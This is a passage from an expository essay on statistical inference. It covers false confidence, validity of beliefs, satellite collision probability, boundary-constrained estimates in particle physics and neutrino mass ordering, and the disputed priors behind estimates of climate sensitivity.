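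Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, answers the objection with a simulation. The true line has intercept 0.3 and slope 0.1, so it crosses zero at −3. Each of the 1,000 data sets has 25 points, with horizontal positions drawn between −2 and 2 and normal errors of standard deviation 1. Martin used a standard default prior to compute the posterior probability of the false hypothesis that the line crosses zero above −1, and reports a very high rate of false confidence at every level.

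A direct calculation with these settings supports a weaker conclusion, because the false hypothesis gets a posterior probability above 50% in about two-thirds of data sets but above 95% in only about 2%. The posterior would therefore often mislead someone who acts on the more probable hypothesis, but rarely someone who waits for 95%.

*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* simulates data sets of ten measurements from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The coefficient of variation, σ/μ, is therefore 10, so the hypothesis that it is at most 9 is false. The posterior from a reference prior designed for this parameter usually gave that hypothesis a probability close to 1.

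The reason is easier to see in terms of μ/σ, the reciprocal of the coefficient of variation. The coefficient is at most 9 whenever μ/σ is negative or at least 1/9, so the hypothesis excludes only values of μ/σ between 0 and 0.111. Ten measurements determine μ/σ with a standard error of about 0.32. The probability of such a narrow interval therefore can't exceed about 14%, whatever the data, and the false hypothesis always gets at least 86%. Like the hypothesis in the proof, it includes everything outside a small set, although this is not obvious from the words "at most 9".

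Martin currently conjectures that false confidence tends to arise when a hypothesis concerns a non-linear function of the parameters, such as a ratio or a distance. Nobody has yet fully characterised the affected hypotheses, so an analyst has to check each case.

### Ratios and the Gleser–Hwang theorem

Ratios are hard to estimate by any method when the denominator may be close to zero. In 1987 Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang proved that, in a broad class of such problems, any procedure that always returns a bounded interval has coverage arbitrarily close to zero for some parameter values.

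The regression line shows why. If the intercept stays at 0.3 while the slope shrinks towards zero, the crossing point moves towards minus infinity, and the data become almost indistinguishable from data with a slope of exactly zero. A procedure that returns only bounded intervals will nearly always stop short of some distant value, say minus one million, when given data like these. Once the true crossing point lies far enough beyond that value, nearly every interval misses it.

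An equal-tailed 95% credible interval from a proper posterior always has finite ends, so the theorem applies to it under any prior. Edgar Fieller's classical method achieves 95% coverage for a ratio of normal means by sometimes returning the whole real line, which is a reasonable answer when the data cannot exclude a denominator of zero. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* concedes that such problems may rarely matter in practice, but treats them as useful tests of a theory of inference.

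### A formal definition of validity

Avoiding false confidence for every hypothesis requires degrees of belief that need not add up to 1. Let b_x(A) be the belief that a method gives to hypothesis A after data x. The method is valid if

Pr_θ{ b_X(A) ≥ 1 − α } ≤ α

for every α between 0 and 1, every hypothesis A, and every θ outside A. A false hypothesis then gets a belief of 95% or more in at most 5% of data sets. The same α appears twice so that a belief of 95% has the same meaning in every problem.

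Ordinary posteriors for continuous parameters cannot meet this condition, because they assign probability 1 to the false hypothesis that θ differs from its true value, whatever the data.

A valid method gives each hypothesis A both a lower and an upper probability. The lower is the belief b_x(A), and the upper, often called plausibility, is 1 minus the belief in not-A. With poor tracking data, "collision" and "no collision" can both have low belief and high plausibility.

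Balch and colleagues show that an ordinary confidence region provides valid beliefs. Their construction assigns belief 1 − α to every hypothesis that contains the whole region, and zero to all others. A false hypothesis can contain the region only if the region misses the true value, which happens in at most a share α of data sets.

Validity alone does not make a method useful, since a method that assigns no belief to any hypothesis is valid. Raner (2026), in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*, observes that valid methods for the same problem range from nearly uninformative to highly informative, and proposes ranking them by the expected size of their confidence sets.

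### Uncertainty ellipsoids and their cost

Balch and colleagues propose drawing a confidence ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position. Whenever the two ellipsoids come within R of each other, the operator moves a satellite or, if time allows, collects more tracking data. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations contains its satellite with 99.9% confidence. If the satellites are going to collide, the chance that two such ellipsoids stay more than R apart is at most 0.227%.

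Balch and colleagues describe 0.227% as a cap on the operational probability of collision. The true rate per conjunction would be far lower, because few conjunctions involve objects on a collision course. The guarantee assumes that the errors are normal and unbiased and that their covariances are correct. They acknowledge that these assumptions may fail when a prediction is made too far ahead or from too few observations.

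Hejduk and colleagues tested a similar rule on about 11,000 past conjunctions of twelve NASA spacecraft. Their version required a manoeuvre whenever the 95% ellipse for the gap touched the collision disc. They concentrated on conjunctions where dilution had lowered the collision probability. Two days before closest approach, the 1-in-10,000 threshold would have required 48 manoeuvres and the ellipse rule 364. Over the last three days before closest approach, the ellipse rule would have required between 6.4 and 10.2 times as many manoeuvres as the threshold.

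The difference comes from the conjunctions with the worst data. If the errors are equal in both directions, the two rules require nearly the same manoeuvres at about S = 15R. For smaller errors, the probability threshold is more cautious. For larger errors, it misses more than 5% of head-on collisions, and the ellipse rule requires extra manoeuvres to keep that rate at 5%.

Hejduk and colleagues accept that a low collision probability from poor data does not show that a satellite is safe, but they defend the threshold as a way of deciding when to act. They argue that operators should need positive evidence before making a manoeuvre, because manoeuvres interrupt scientific work and carry their own risks, such as a stuck thruster. They also point out that about 95% of debris large enough to destroy a spacecraft is too small to track. Operators launch satellites despite that risk, and Hejduk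 and colleagues would treat ambiguous conjunctions as a small addition to it.

This is a reasonable argument about priorities, but it leaves the computed probability without its ordinary meaning for any single conjunction. The comparison with untracked debris is also imperfect, because further tracking can often resolve an ambiguous conjunction, while operators can do nothing about an object they cannot see.

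### Confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, argue that operators could keep a probability-like number if they computed it differently. They define the confidence that the true distance is at most δ as the probability of estimating a distance at least as large as the observed one if the true distance were exactly δ. For an observed distance of 5, with S = 2.5 and R = 2, the confidence in a collision is 22%, compared with a flat-prior posterior probability of 5%.

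One simulation study placed satellites at a true distance of 1.99, just close enough to collide, and generated 100,000 data sets for each level of error. As the error grew, the flat-prior probability of a safe pass rose towards 1. The study's own measure of confidence in a safe pass exceeded 95% in only about 5% of data sets at every level of error.

When R is much smaller than S, the confidence in a collision is approximately exp(−D²/2S²), which is the flat-prior probability divided by its highest possible value for the same R and S. An operator could therefore undo the dilution by doing this division. The result is a p-value for the hypothesis of a collision, and acting whenever it is above 5% is nearly the same as using the 95% ellipse.

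Cunen and colleagues went further and wrote that confidence distributions are free of false confidence. Martin, Balch and Ferson gave a counterexample in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (2021). Suppose the true distance is 2 and S = 4. The hypothesis that the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5 is then false, but the confidence distribution gives it about 96% or more, whatever the data. Martin and colleagues concede that satellite operators only need to know whether the distance is above or below R, and that the method is reliable for such one-sided statements.

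*Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* replies that nobody needs validity for every hypothesis. It also notes that the confidence distribution gives positive probability to a distance of exactly zero. The theorem assumes a density, so it does not cover this case, and no false hypothesis gets excessive confidence when the true distance is zero. But the true distance is practically never exactly zero, and the counterexample at a distance of 2 still holds.

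The same paper objects that valid beliefs can be useless for a yes-or-no decision. If the true distance is exactly R, the valid belief in a collision is zero in half of all data sets, so an operator who waits for positive belief will often fail to act. That is a good reason not to use the lower probability as the trigger for action. The ellipsoid rule uses the upper probability instead, since it requires action whenever a collision remains plausible.

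### Current practice

Operators still use the collision probability. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, an April 2025 conference paper by Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, describes it as a standard basis for managing collision risk. Some teams guard against dilution by reporting the highest probability that any amount of error could produce, which is 1.5% for an estimated gap of 5R. They compare this maximum with fixed thresholds such as 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. According to Elkantassi and colleagues, these thresholds evolved with little formal thought about where they should lie.

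*Space Oddity?* (2021) proposed estimating the miss distance directly, with confidence intervals and p-values. In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025), Carpenter, Davison and colleagues likewise recommend assessing how likely the data are to make a dangerous conjunction look safe.

Elkantassi and colleagues prove that the standard collision probability never exceeds their p-value for a collision. In outline, the collision disc lies inside a half-plane whose edge touches it, and the normal distribution gives that half-plane a probability equal to the p-value. If the error has standard deviation S in each direction and the estimated gap is 5R, the p-value rises from 0.6% at S = 1.6R to 42% at S = 20R, so larger errors do not dilute it.

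However, this p-value is an approximation that works well only when the errors are small compared with the distance. When S is much larger than R, it falls below 10% for about 44% of head-on collisions, whereas an exact p-value would do so for only 10%. The cause is again the curvature of the circle. *Space Oddity?* also describes a more accurate p-value.

The 2025 paper applied both measures to a NASA set of about 75,000 real conjunctions, using data from around 12 hours before closest approach. The collision probability reached 1 in 10,000 in 315 of them. The p-value was above 1 in 10,000 in 11,576, which is too many for operators to act on. Raising the p-value threshold to 10% reduced that number to 5,246 but left out 79 of the 315 conjunctions flagged by collision probability. None of the conjunctions ended in a collision, so the counts measure how much work each rule would create, not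 how many collisions it would prevent.

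## A quantity that cannot be negative: particle searches and neutrino mass

Many physical quantities have a lower limit that their measurements can cross. A mass, for example, cannot be negative, but measurement error can push an estimate of it below zero. Similarly, physicists searching for a new particle count events in a detector and subtract the number they expect from background radiation. If there is no new particle, the remainder is negative about half the time.

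The obvious default prior is flat over the allowed values and zero elsewhere. This keeps impossible values out of the posterior, but the resulting bounds lose the exact calibration that a flat prior gives for an unrestricted normal mean.

### Lower bounds that are always wrong

Fraser simplifies the search to one normal measurement y of a signal θ, with standard deviation 1 and θ at least zero. Under the flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred at y, cut off at zero and rescaled. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ(u) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. The part of the curve above zero has area Φ(y), so for θ ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0

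π(θ | y) = φ(y − θ) / Φ(y)

Pr(θ > t | y) = Φ(y − t) / Φ(y)

A 95% lower bound is the value of t that makes the second expression 0.95. The expression equals 1 at t = 0 and falls as t rises, so the bound is above zero for every possible y. The same is true at any level below 100%. If the true signal is zero, all these lower bounds are therefore wrong in every data set.

| True signal | Coverage of the 95% lower bound | Coverage of the 50% lower bound |
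|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 67% | practically 0% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 14% |
| 1 | 95% | 38% |
| 2 | 95% | 49% |

With n measurements, the standard deviation of their average is 1/√n, and the table still applies if the signal is expressed in units of that standard deviation. The bounds move towards zero as n grows but never reach it, so their coverage at zero signal stays at 0%, whereas the coverage error in the earlier example of a vector's length shrank like 1/√n. More data do help with any fixed positive signal. For example, after 100 measurements a signal of 0.1 is one standard deviation from zero, where the 95% bound has nearly the right coverage.

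The size of the error matters as well as its frequency. If y = 0, the 95% lower bound is only 0.06, which is too close to zero for anyone to announce a new particle. The 50% bound is 0.67, which is more misleading as a summary of an experiment that found nothing.

### An empty confidence interval

The standard 95% upper confidence limit, y + 1.645, has exact coverage at every true signal. But if y = −2, the limit is −0.36, and the interval contains no allowed value. When there is no signal, y falls below −1.645 in 5% of data sets, and these are the 5% in which the interval misses the true value. A physicist who gets such a result therefore knows that the interval is wrong. A result of −1.6 is hardly better, because the limit of 0.04 makes the experiment look far more precise than it was.

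The flat prior gives a sensible 95% upper limit here, t = 1.05, which solves Φ(−2 − t) = 0.05 × Φ(−2). Although this prior's posterior gives unreliable lower bounds, its upper limits have at least 95% coverage at every true signal. A limit falls below θ only if Φ(y − θ) is below 0.05 × Φ(y), and so below 0.05, which happens in at most 5% of data sets.

The formula also makes sense without a prior. Because θ is at least zero, the measurement error y − θ cannot be greater than y. The ratio Φ(y − t)/Φ(y) is the probability that a normal error is below y − t, given that it is below y. After a measurement of −2, we know that the error was −2 or lower, and the posterior accounts for this while the standard limit does not.

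The two-observation example of Berger and colleagues shows why such knowledge matters. Their rule's 75% coverage averages 100% when the observations differ and 50% when they agree. A frequentist can recover these two figures by calculating coverage separately for each value of |x₁ − x₂|, which is legitimate because the difference is 0 or 2 with equal probability whatever θ is.

The standard upper limit has a similar defect. With no signal, it is right in every data set with y above −1.645 and wrong in all the others, so its 95% coverage is a weighted average of 100% and 0%. The same remedy is not available here, because how often measurements fall below −1.645 depends on the unknown signal. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that frequentists have no established theory of what to condition on, and they count automatic conditioning as an advantage of Bayesian methods. It is a real advantage,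 but Fraser's lower bounds show that it does not guarantee calibration.

### The Feldman–Cousins construction

In 1998 the physicists Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins proposed a confidence interval that respects the boundary and is never empty. Chebat, Yèche and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmological neutrino mass*, describe the method, which works as follows for Fraser's problem:

1. Take a possible signal μ. For each possible measurement x, find the allowed signal that fits x best. This is x itself if x is positive, and zero otherwise.
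2. Divide the likelihood of μ by the likelihood of that best fit. The ratio is exp(−(x − μ)²/2) for positive x and exp(xμ − μ²/2) for negative x.
3. Accept values of x in order of decreasing ratio until their total probability under μ is 95%.
4. Repeat this for every μ. The confidence set for an actual measurement contains every μ that accepts it.

The third step guarantees 95% coverage at every allowed signal. The set always contains the best-fitting allowed signal, whose ratio is 1, so it cannot be empty. (Chebat and colleagues print the wrong denominator for measurements below the boundary, but their main limit agrees with the correct formula.)

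| Measurement | Standard 95% upper limit | Feldman–Cousins | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| −1 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.41 |
| −2 | −0.36 (empty) | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| −3 | −1.36 (empty) | 0.42 | 0.82 |

All three limits tighten as the measurement becomes more negative, even though the experiment's precision is the same in every row. The flat prior reduces this effect most.

The Feldman–Cousins interval also changes from an upper limit to a two-sided interval as the measurement x rises. Its lower end rises above zero once x exceeds 1.645, and for large x the interval becomes the usual x ± 1.96. It therefore excludes zero in 5% of experiments with no signal, compared with 2.5% for an interval with equal tails. Fraser objects to intervals whose tail probabilities vary like this, because the lower end, which is the one that matters for detecting a particle, moves off the background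 level too easily. Fraser would fix the confidence level of each bound separately.

*Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models* (Carzon, Masserano and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models with no usable formula for the likelihood. The method ranks parameter values by posterior density, then uses simulated or labelled data to learn the cutoff that gives correct coverage at each value. In one example, which infers the properties of stars from a biased sample, the original credible sets almost never contained the true values in large parts of the parameter space. The adjusted 90% sets had close to 90% coverage throughout.

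### A strong claim about neutrino masses

The same boundary problem arises when cosmologists estimate the three masses of neutrinos, very light particles that fill the universe. Neutrinos change type as they travel, and experiments on this process, called oscillation, have measured the differences between the squared masses but not the masses themselves. One difference is about 0.000075 eV² and the other about 0.0025 eV², where the electronvolt (eV) is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass.

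Two arrangements are consistent with these differences. In both, two masses are close together, and the third is heavier in the normal ordering and lighter in the inverted ordering. If the lightest mass is zero, the other two are about 0.009 and 0.050 eV in the normal ordering, for a total of 0.059 eV. In the inverted ordering both are about 0.05 eV, for a total of about 0.10 eV. Cosmological data are mainly sensitive to the total, so a low enough upper limit on it would rule out the inverted ordering.

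In 2017 the upper limit on the sum of the neutrino masses was about 0.13 eV, which ruled out neither the normal nor the inverted ordering. Simpson, Jimenez and colleagues (2017), in *Strong Bayesian Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy*, nevertheless calculated odds of 42:1 for the normal ordering. They used a hierarchical prior, which they called minimally informative, in which all three masses come from one lognormal distribution with unknown centre and spread.

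A simpler version of their calculation, with a prior that is flat in the logarithm of each mass, shows where the odds come from. The oscillation data fix each difference of squared masses to within a small margin. On the logarithmic scale, the width of that margin is proportional to 1/m², which gives smaller masses more weight. The middle mass can be as low as 0.009 eV in the normal ordering but must be at least 0.05 eV in the inverted one, so the normal ordering gets about 32 times as much weight before any cosmological data are included.

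Without cosmological data, the hierarchical prior hides this effect because it also gives weight to three large, nearly equal masses, which fit both orderings, so the odds are only 2.6:1. The cosmological limit rules out the nearly equal masses, and the inverted ordering has little prior weight anywhere else.

Schwetz, Freese and colleagues (2017) made this argument within weeks, in *Comment on "Strong Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy"*, and concluded that the result came almost entirely from the prior. In earlier analyses, the priors gave roughly even odds, and the cosmological data then moved them to between 2:1 and 3:1.

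The original team has since replied that their prior treats the three masses alike and gives even odds before the oscillation data. Both descriptions are correct. The two sides disagree about whether the oscillation measurements should count as evidence about the ordering through the prior volume they leave for each one. Counting them this way is reasonable for someone who believes that the masses have a common origin and could lie anywhere over many powers of ten. But that is a substantial belief about physics, so the 42:1 odds should not be read as the result of updating a neutral prior on the data.

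### The reference prior for neutrino masses

Simpson and colleagues supported their choice with a theorem that the Jeffreys prior is least informative. Heavens and Sellentin (2018) point out in *Objective Bayesian analysis of neutrino masses and hierarchy* that astronomers often call a prior proportional to 1/m the Jeffreys prior. Jeffreys's general rule, however, gives a different prior for these experiments.

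Heavens and Sellentin derived the reference prior from what the experiments measure: two differences of squared masses and the sum of the masses. Each measurement has roughly normal error of constant size, so its Fisher information is constant and its reference prior is flat. The experiments are independent, so the joint prior is the product of the three flat priors, and the order of the parameters doesn't matter. Converting to the lightest, middle and heaviest masses multiplies the density by the determinant of the change of variables:

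π(m_L, m_M, m_H) ∝ m_L m_M + m_L m_H + m_M m_H

This prior gives more weight to larger masses, the opposite of the logarithmic prior. It led to odds of 5.1:1 for the normal ordering, which Heavens and Sellentin called inconclusive.

Their result is easy to reproduce. Since the prior is flat in the total mass, the cosmological odds for the normal ordering are the area of the cosmological likelihood above 0.059 eV divided by its area above 0.099 eV. Their likelihood is a Gaussian centred at zero with a standard deviation of 0.06 eV, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. The oscillation data at that time favoured the normal ordering by a further factor of 1.5, so the combined odds are about 4.9.

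Heavens and Sellentin argue that when priors give such different odds from the same data, the extra information must come from the priors. This is a good reason to distrust 42:1, but it does not make 5.1:1 correct. The reference prior is minimally informative about the quantities the experiments measure, whereas the question was about the ordering.

### The DESI limits

Since then, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona has mapped millions of galaxies. Neutrinos affect the expansion of the universe because they behave like radiation early on and like matter later. In *Constraints on Neutrino Physics from DESI DR2 BAO and DR1 Full Shape*, Elbers, Aviles and colleagues (2025) combined DESI's measurements of cosmic expansion with observations of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe.

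The likelihood for the total mass was close to a normal curve centred at −0.036 eV with a standard deviation of 0.043 eV. In units of the standard deviation, this is Fraser's problem with a measurement of −0.84, and his formula gives the published flat-prior limit of 0.064 eV.

| Cosmological model and allowed total mass | Method | 95% upper limit (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant dark energy, at least 0 | Flat prior | 0.064 |
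| Constant dark energy, at least 0 | Feldman–Cousins | 0.053 |
| Constant dark energy, at least 0.059 | Flat prior | 0.105 |
| Constant dark energy, at least 0.10 | Flat prior | 0.135 |
| Evolving dark energy, at least 0 | Flat prior | 0.163 |
| Evolving dark energy, at least 0 | Feldman–Cousins | 0.177 |

Chebat and colleagues also obtained 0.053 eV. A later analysis, *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), added galaxy clustering data and reported 0.0624 eV. *Cosmological implications of DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) used newer microwave data from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope and again found a best fit below zero under constant dark energy.

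The Feldman–Cousins limit of 0.053 eV is below the smallest total that oscillation experiments allow, so it excludes every possible set of neutrino masses. Like an empty interval, it gives no useful information about the mass, but it is a sign that something may be wrong with the data or the model.

The flat-prior limit gives no such warning. It looks like a tight measurement that just permits the normal ordering, but about 93% of the posterior lies below 0.059 eV. Raising the prior's lower bound to 0.059 eV gives a limit of 0.105 eV, which looks unproblematic because the posterior always has total probability 1 within the allowed range, however badly that range fits the data.

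Elbers and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with an effective mass that could be negative. The result was about three standard deviations from the oscillation minimum. They suggest that, if the data contain no unknown errors, the conflict could indicate new physics, which need not involve neutrinos. If the model allows dark energy to change over time, the centre of the likelihood moves to a positive mass and the conflict disappears. This change more than doubles the limit, so it matters far more here than the choice between the flat prior and Feldman–Cousins.

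### Do the data now outweigh the prior?

Elbers and colleagues also compared the two mass orderings. With even prior odds and a flat prior on the lightest mass, they found a 91% probability for the normal ordering, or odds of 10:1. With two alternative treatments of the microwave data, the odds were 6:1 and 8:1.

The 2017 team reached much higher odds from the DESI results. They had conceded in *Neutrino Masses and Mass Hierarchy* (2022) that the evidence always depends on the prior. In *From Evidence to Evident*, Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026) argue that the data settle the question under any reasonable prior. They report odds of about 510:1 under the reference prior of Heavens and Sellentin and about 11,000:1 under their own. Two further priors gave 2,300:1 and 11,000:1, so most of the remaining difference comes from using a logarithmic scale for mass, not from the hierarchical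 structure.

All four figures are above 100:1, the level that the paper calls decisive. But they include the oscillation experiments' own evidence for the normal ordering, which the paper states as a factor of 21. Dividing by 21 leaves about 24:1 from cosmology under the reference prior and more than 500:1 under the logarithmic one. The cosmological evidence is therefore decisive under one prior and not under the other. (The factor itself seems to be an error, since the formula in the paper, exp(9.4/2), equals about 110. Correcting it would raise the totals but not the contribution from cosmology.)

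With evolving dark energy, the paper's odds under the reference prior are above 40:1. Most of this again comes from the oscillation experiments, and its own fit to the cosmological data implies only about 3:1.

The odds also don't measure how well either ordering fits. If dark energy is constant, the smallest possible total neutrino masses for the normal and inverted orderings are 2.2 and 3.1 standard deviations above the centre of the cosmological likelihood, so the calculation compares two poor fits. Jimenez and colleagues explicitly take the DESI constraints at face value.

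They also compare the priors by how well each predicted the data, and report odds of 4,700:1 for their prior over the reference prior. This figure depends on the largest mass that the priors allow. The density of the reference prior grows with the square of the masses, so its total over three masses grows with the fifth power of the cutoff. Doubling the cutoff from 0.5 to 1 eV makes that total about 32 times as large, with nearly all of it at masses that the data exclude, and the reported odds rise to about 140,000:1. No measurement determines the cutoff, so these odds are not evidence that one prior is better than the other.

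## Climate sensitivity: how the default prior changes an estimate

Climate scientists have argued for two decades about the right default prior for one number. Equilibrium climate sensitivity, S, is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. Doubling it traps about 4 extra watts of heat per square metre, a quantity written F. The planet then warms until it radiates that much more heat to space. If each degree of warming adds λ watts per square metre to the outgoing heat, then

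S = F/λ

Scientists call λ the feedback parameter. It is inversely related to S, just as specific weight is to specific volume in von Kries's example.

### What a flat prior on S implies

Changing variables turns a flat prior on λ into a density for S proportional to 1/S², and a flat prior on S into a density for λ proportional to 1/λ². If S lies between 1 and 20 °C, the prior probability that it exceeds 10 °C is 53% with a flat prior on S but 5% with a flat prior on λ.

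Suppose that observations give an estimate of 1.6 for λ, with a normal error of standard deviation 0.6. The corresponding value of S is 2.5 °C. The posterior then depends on the prior and on the highest value of S that the analyst allows:

| Highest S allowed | Flat on S: median | Flat on S: 95% upper bound | Flat on λ: median | Flat on λ: 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 3.7 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
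| 20 °C | 4.5 | 16.8 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 100 °C | 12.3 | 89 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

With the flat prior on S, the upper bound mostly reflects the cut-off. As S grows, λ = F/S approaches zero, which the data cannot completely rule out, so the likelihood levels off at about 3% of its peak instead of falling to zero. Each extra degree of allowed range then adds nearly the same amount to the posterior's total before normalization, so without a cut-off the posterior is improper. The 1/S² prior shrinks fast enough to prevent this.

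The flat prior on S is also badly calibrated here. If S is 2.5 °C and the cut-off is 20 °C, the posterior median is too high in about 80% of data sets instead of half. A flat prior on λ, with no cut-off, gives exactly calibrated bounds, as it does for any normal mean with known variance.

### The argument over the flat prior

Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, showed that any probability for S depends critically on the investigators' prior assumptions. They proposed suiting the prior to the purpose of the forecast by making it flat in the quantity the user wants to know. A prior flat in S gave a 5–95% range reaching 11.6 °C. For warming this century, they gave a median of 2.4 °C and a range of 1.4 to 4.1 °C, labelled in the abstract as both 10–90% and 5–95%.

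Bernardo's reference priors also depend on the quantity being estimated, but they vary with how informative the data are about it. The prior that Frame and colleagues proposed is flat in that quantity regardless of the data.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used flat priors on S in its 2007 report. It restated a 2006 study by Forster and Gregory using the same observations, but with a flat prior on S in place of what was in effect a nearly flat prior on λ. In *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, Lewis (2014) reports that this raised the study's median from about 1.5 or 1.6 °C to 2.4 °C, and its 95% bound from about 3.5 °C to 14.2 °C.

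In *comment on frame et al* (2006), the climate scientist James Annan welcomed Frame and colleagues' demonstration that several natural ways of describing ignorance lead to markedly different conclusions, which makes the choice among them fairly arbitrary. In 2011 he and Julia Hargreaves published a longer critique (abstract reproduced in Curry, *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, 2011). They argued that the flat prior on S has unacceptable properties, that its results depend on the upper cut-off, and that no prior represents complete ignorance. With priors they considered reasonable, including a Cauchy distribution that gives less weight to extreme values, the 95% limit was close to 4 °C.

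Annan and Hargreaves wanted a prior that scientists could defend as a judgement about the climate, whereas Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, wanted to remove such judgements.

### Lewis's reanalysis of Frame and colleagues

In 2013 Lewis reworked a study by Forest and colleagues, which had compared a simplified climate model with measured surface and ocean temperatures. He then turned to the 2005 paper, whose model had two unknowns, S and a measure of how fast heat mixes down into the ocean. The data were the effective heat capacity, which is the heat the ocean absorbed per degree of surface warming, and the twentieth-century warming caused by greenhouse gases.

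Lewis estimated S in four ways:

1. A flat prior on both unknowns.
2. A Jeffreys prior computed for the two unknowns together.
3. A probability density for the two observed quantities, converted into one for the two unknowns by the change-of-variable rule.
4. A profile likelihood, which uses no prior. For each S it takes the rate of ocean mixing that fits the data best, and it yields approximate confidence intervals.

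The second and third methods gave identical results, with a median of 2.4 °C, and the fourth gave nearly the same range. Correcting an error in the ocean data lowered the median to 2.2 °C. The flat prior raised the median by almost half and nearly tripled the 95% bound.

Lewis also found that the 2005 calculation had used probability densities where it needed likelihoods. Frame, Booth and colleagues accepted this in a 2014 correction and thanked him. The corrections raised their flat-prior upper bound from 11.6 to 14.5 °C, but the team maintained its main conclusion that prior assumptions explained the marked differences between published upper bounds.

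Lewis described the third method's result as unarguably correct. The conversion is correct, but the densities for the observed quantities already contain a choice of prior. *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) makes the same point about many published estimates, which can be reproduced by ordinary Bayesian updating from an unstated prior. The agreement with the profile likelihood is better evidence for Lewis's answer, because that method uses no prior.

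### The 2020 assessment and Lewis's reply

*An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined knowledge of physical feedbacks with evidence from the historical temperature record and ancient climates, using a flat prior on λ. Its median for S was 3.1 °C, with a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. The IPCC's 2021 report adopted roughly the same range.

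Lewis reanalysed the assessment in 2022 with a Jeffreys prior and revised inputs. His median was 2.16 °C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C and a 90% range of 1.55 to 3.2 °C. (Both studies estimate a close proxy for equilibrium sensitivity, based on the first 150 years after an abrupt rise in carbon dioxide.)

It would be easy to attribute the lower estimate to the new prior. Lewis (2025), in *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”*, breaks the change into steps, which show that the prior moved the estimate the other way:

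| Cumulative change | Median S (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Published 2020 result | 3.1 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Corrected likelihoods and Jeffreys prior | 3.23 | 2.3–5.05 |
| Different treatment of the heating from carbon dioxide | 2.82 | 1.95–4.35 |
| Newer IPCC figures for the historical period | 2.64 | 1.85–4.1 |
| Revised evidence from ancient climates | 2.36 | 1.65–3.65 |
| Revised physical feedbacks, mainly clouds | 2.19 | 1.55–3.3 |
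| Revised historical aerosol cooling and warming pattern | 2.16 | 1.55–3.2 |

The prior and the corrected likelihoods contributed about equally to the rise of 0.13 °C in the second row. The prior alone therefore raised the median by less than 0.1 °C, and changes to data and assumptions then lowered it by 1.07 °C. These are Lewis's own calculations, and the share attributed to each later change depends partly on the order in which he made them.

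The prior had little influence because the combined evidence is fairly strong and because a flat prior on λ is already close to the Jeffreys prior for much of that evidence. A flat prior on S would have had more effect, raising the median to about 3.4 °C if we approximate the 2020 posterior with a lognormal distribution.

The historical record alone is much weaker evidence, so the prior dominates. With the 2020 inputs and a flat prior on S from 0 to 20 °C, the posterior median is 8.5 °C and the 95% bound is 18.6 °C. The prior's median and 95% bound are 10 and 19 °C, so the data hardly changed the estimate. Lewis's default prior gives a median of 4.2 °C and a 95% bound of 13.7 °C from the same inputs, even though his correction to the likelihood made high values more plausible.

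Sherwood and Forest (2023) dismissed most of the errors that Lewis alleged as differences of opinion about methods and priors. In May 2025, Sherwood wrote in the public discussion of Lewis's comment that the range had narrowed mainly because Lewis used a prior that few scientists would accept. Lewis answered in his *Final response to the Editor* (2025) that his prior had widened it. With the likelihoods corrected, the 90% range was 2.25 to 4.85 °C under the assessment's prior and 2.3 to 5.05 °C under Lewis's. The second range is slightly wider, which supports Lewis on this point.

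More seriously, Sherwood accused Lewis of reinterpreting the evidence in one direction, by adopting newer IPCC values when they lowered S and rejecting them when they raised it. He named the historical aerosol cooling and warming pattern in particular. Lewis replied that restoring the 2020 values for both, and for clouds, would raise his median only to 2.34 °C.

That reply leaves out the largest step, which Sherwood also disputes. For two of the three lines of evidence, Lewis multiplied the heating from doubled carbon dioxide by 0.86. In climate models, λ usually weakens during the 150 simulated years, so a straight line fitted to the whole period understates the initial heating. Lewis argues that if λ comes from such a line, the heating must come from the same line. Sherwood replies that the assessment had inferred both quantities from the long-run response, and that its original inputs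 reproduce the climate models' own median of about 3.1 °C. Lewis quotes the assessment's definition of S, which uses a fitted line and so favours his reading. This disagreement is about climate physics, so no choice of prior would settle it.

### A prior that depends on the measurements

Lewis's Jeffreys prior for the 2005 data looks very odd as a description of the climate. At S = 5 °C and a moderate rate of ocean mixing, it is less than a hundredth of its peak. Lewis expected most climate scientists to call it ridiculous and say it ruled out high sensitivity in advance. In *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), the statistician Andrew Gelman saw no reason to favour the Jeffreys prior in a given case, and a reader complained that it peaks at zero. Another reader thought the real question was whether anyone believed, before seeing the data, that values between 10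 and 20 °C were plausible.

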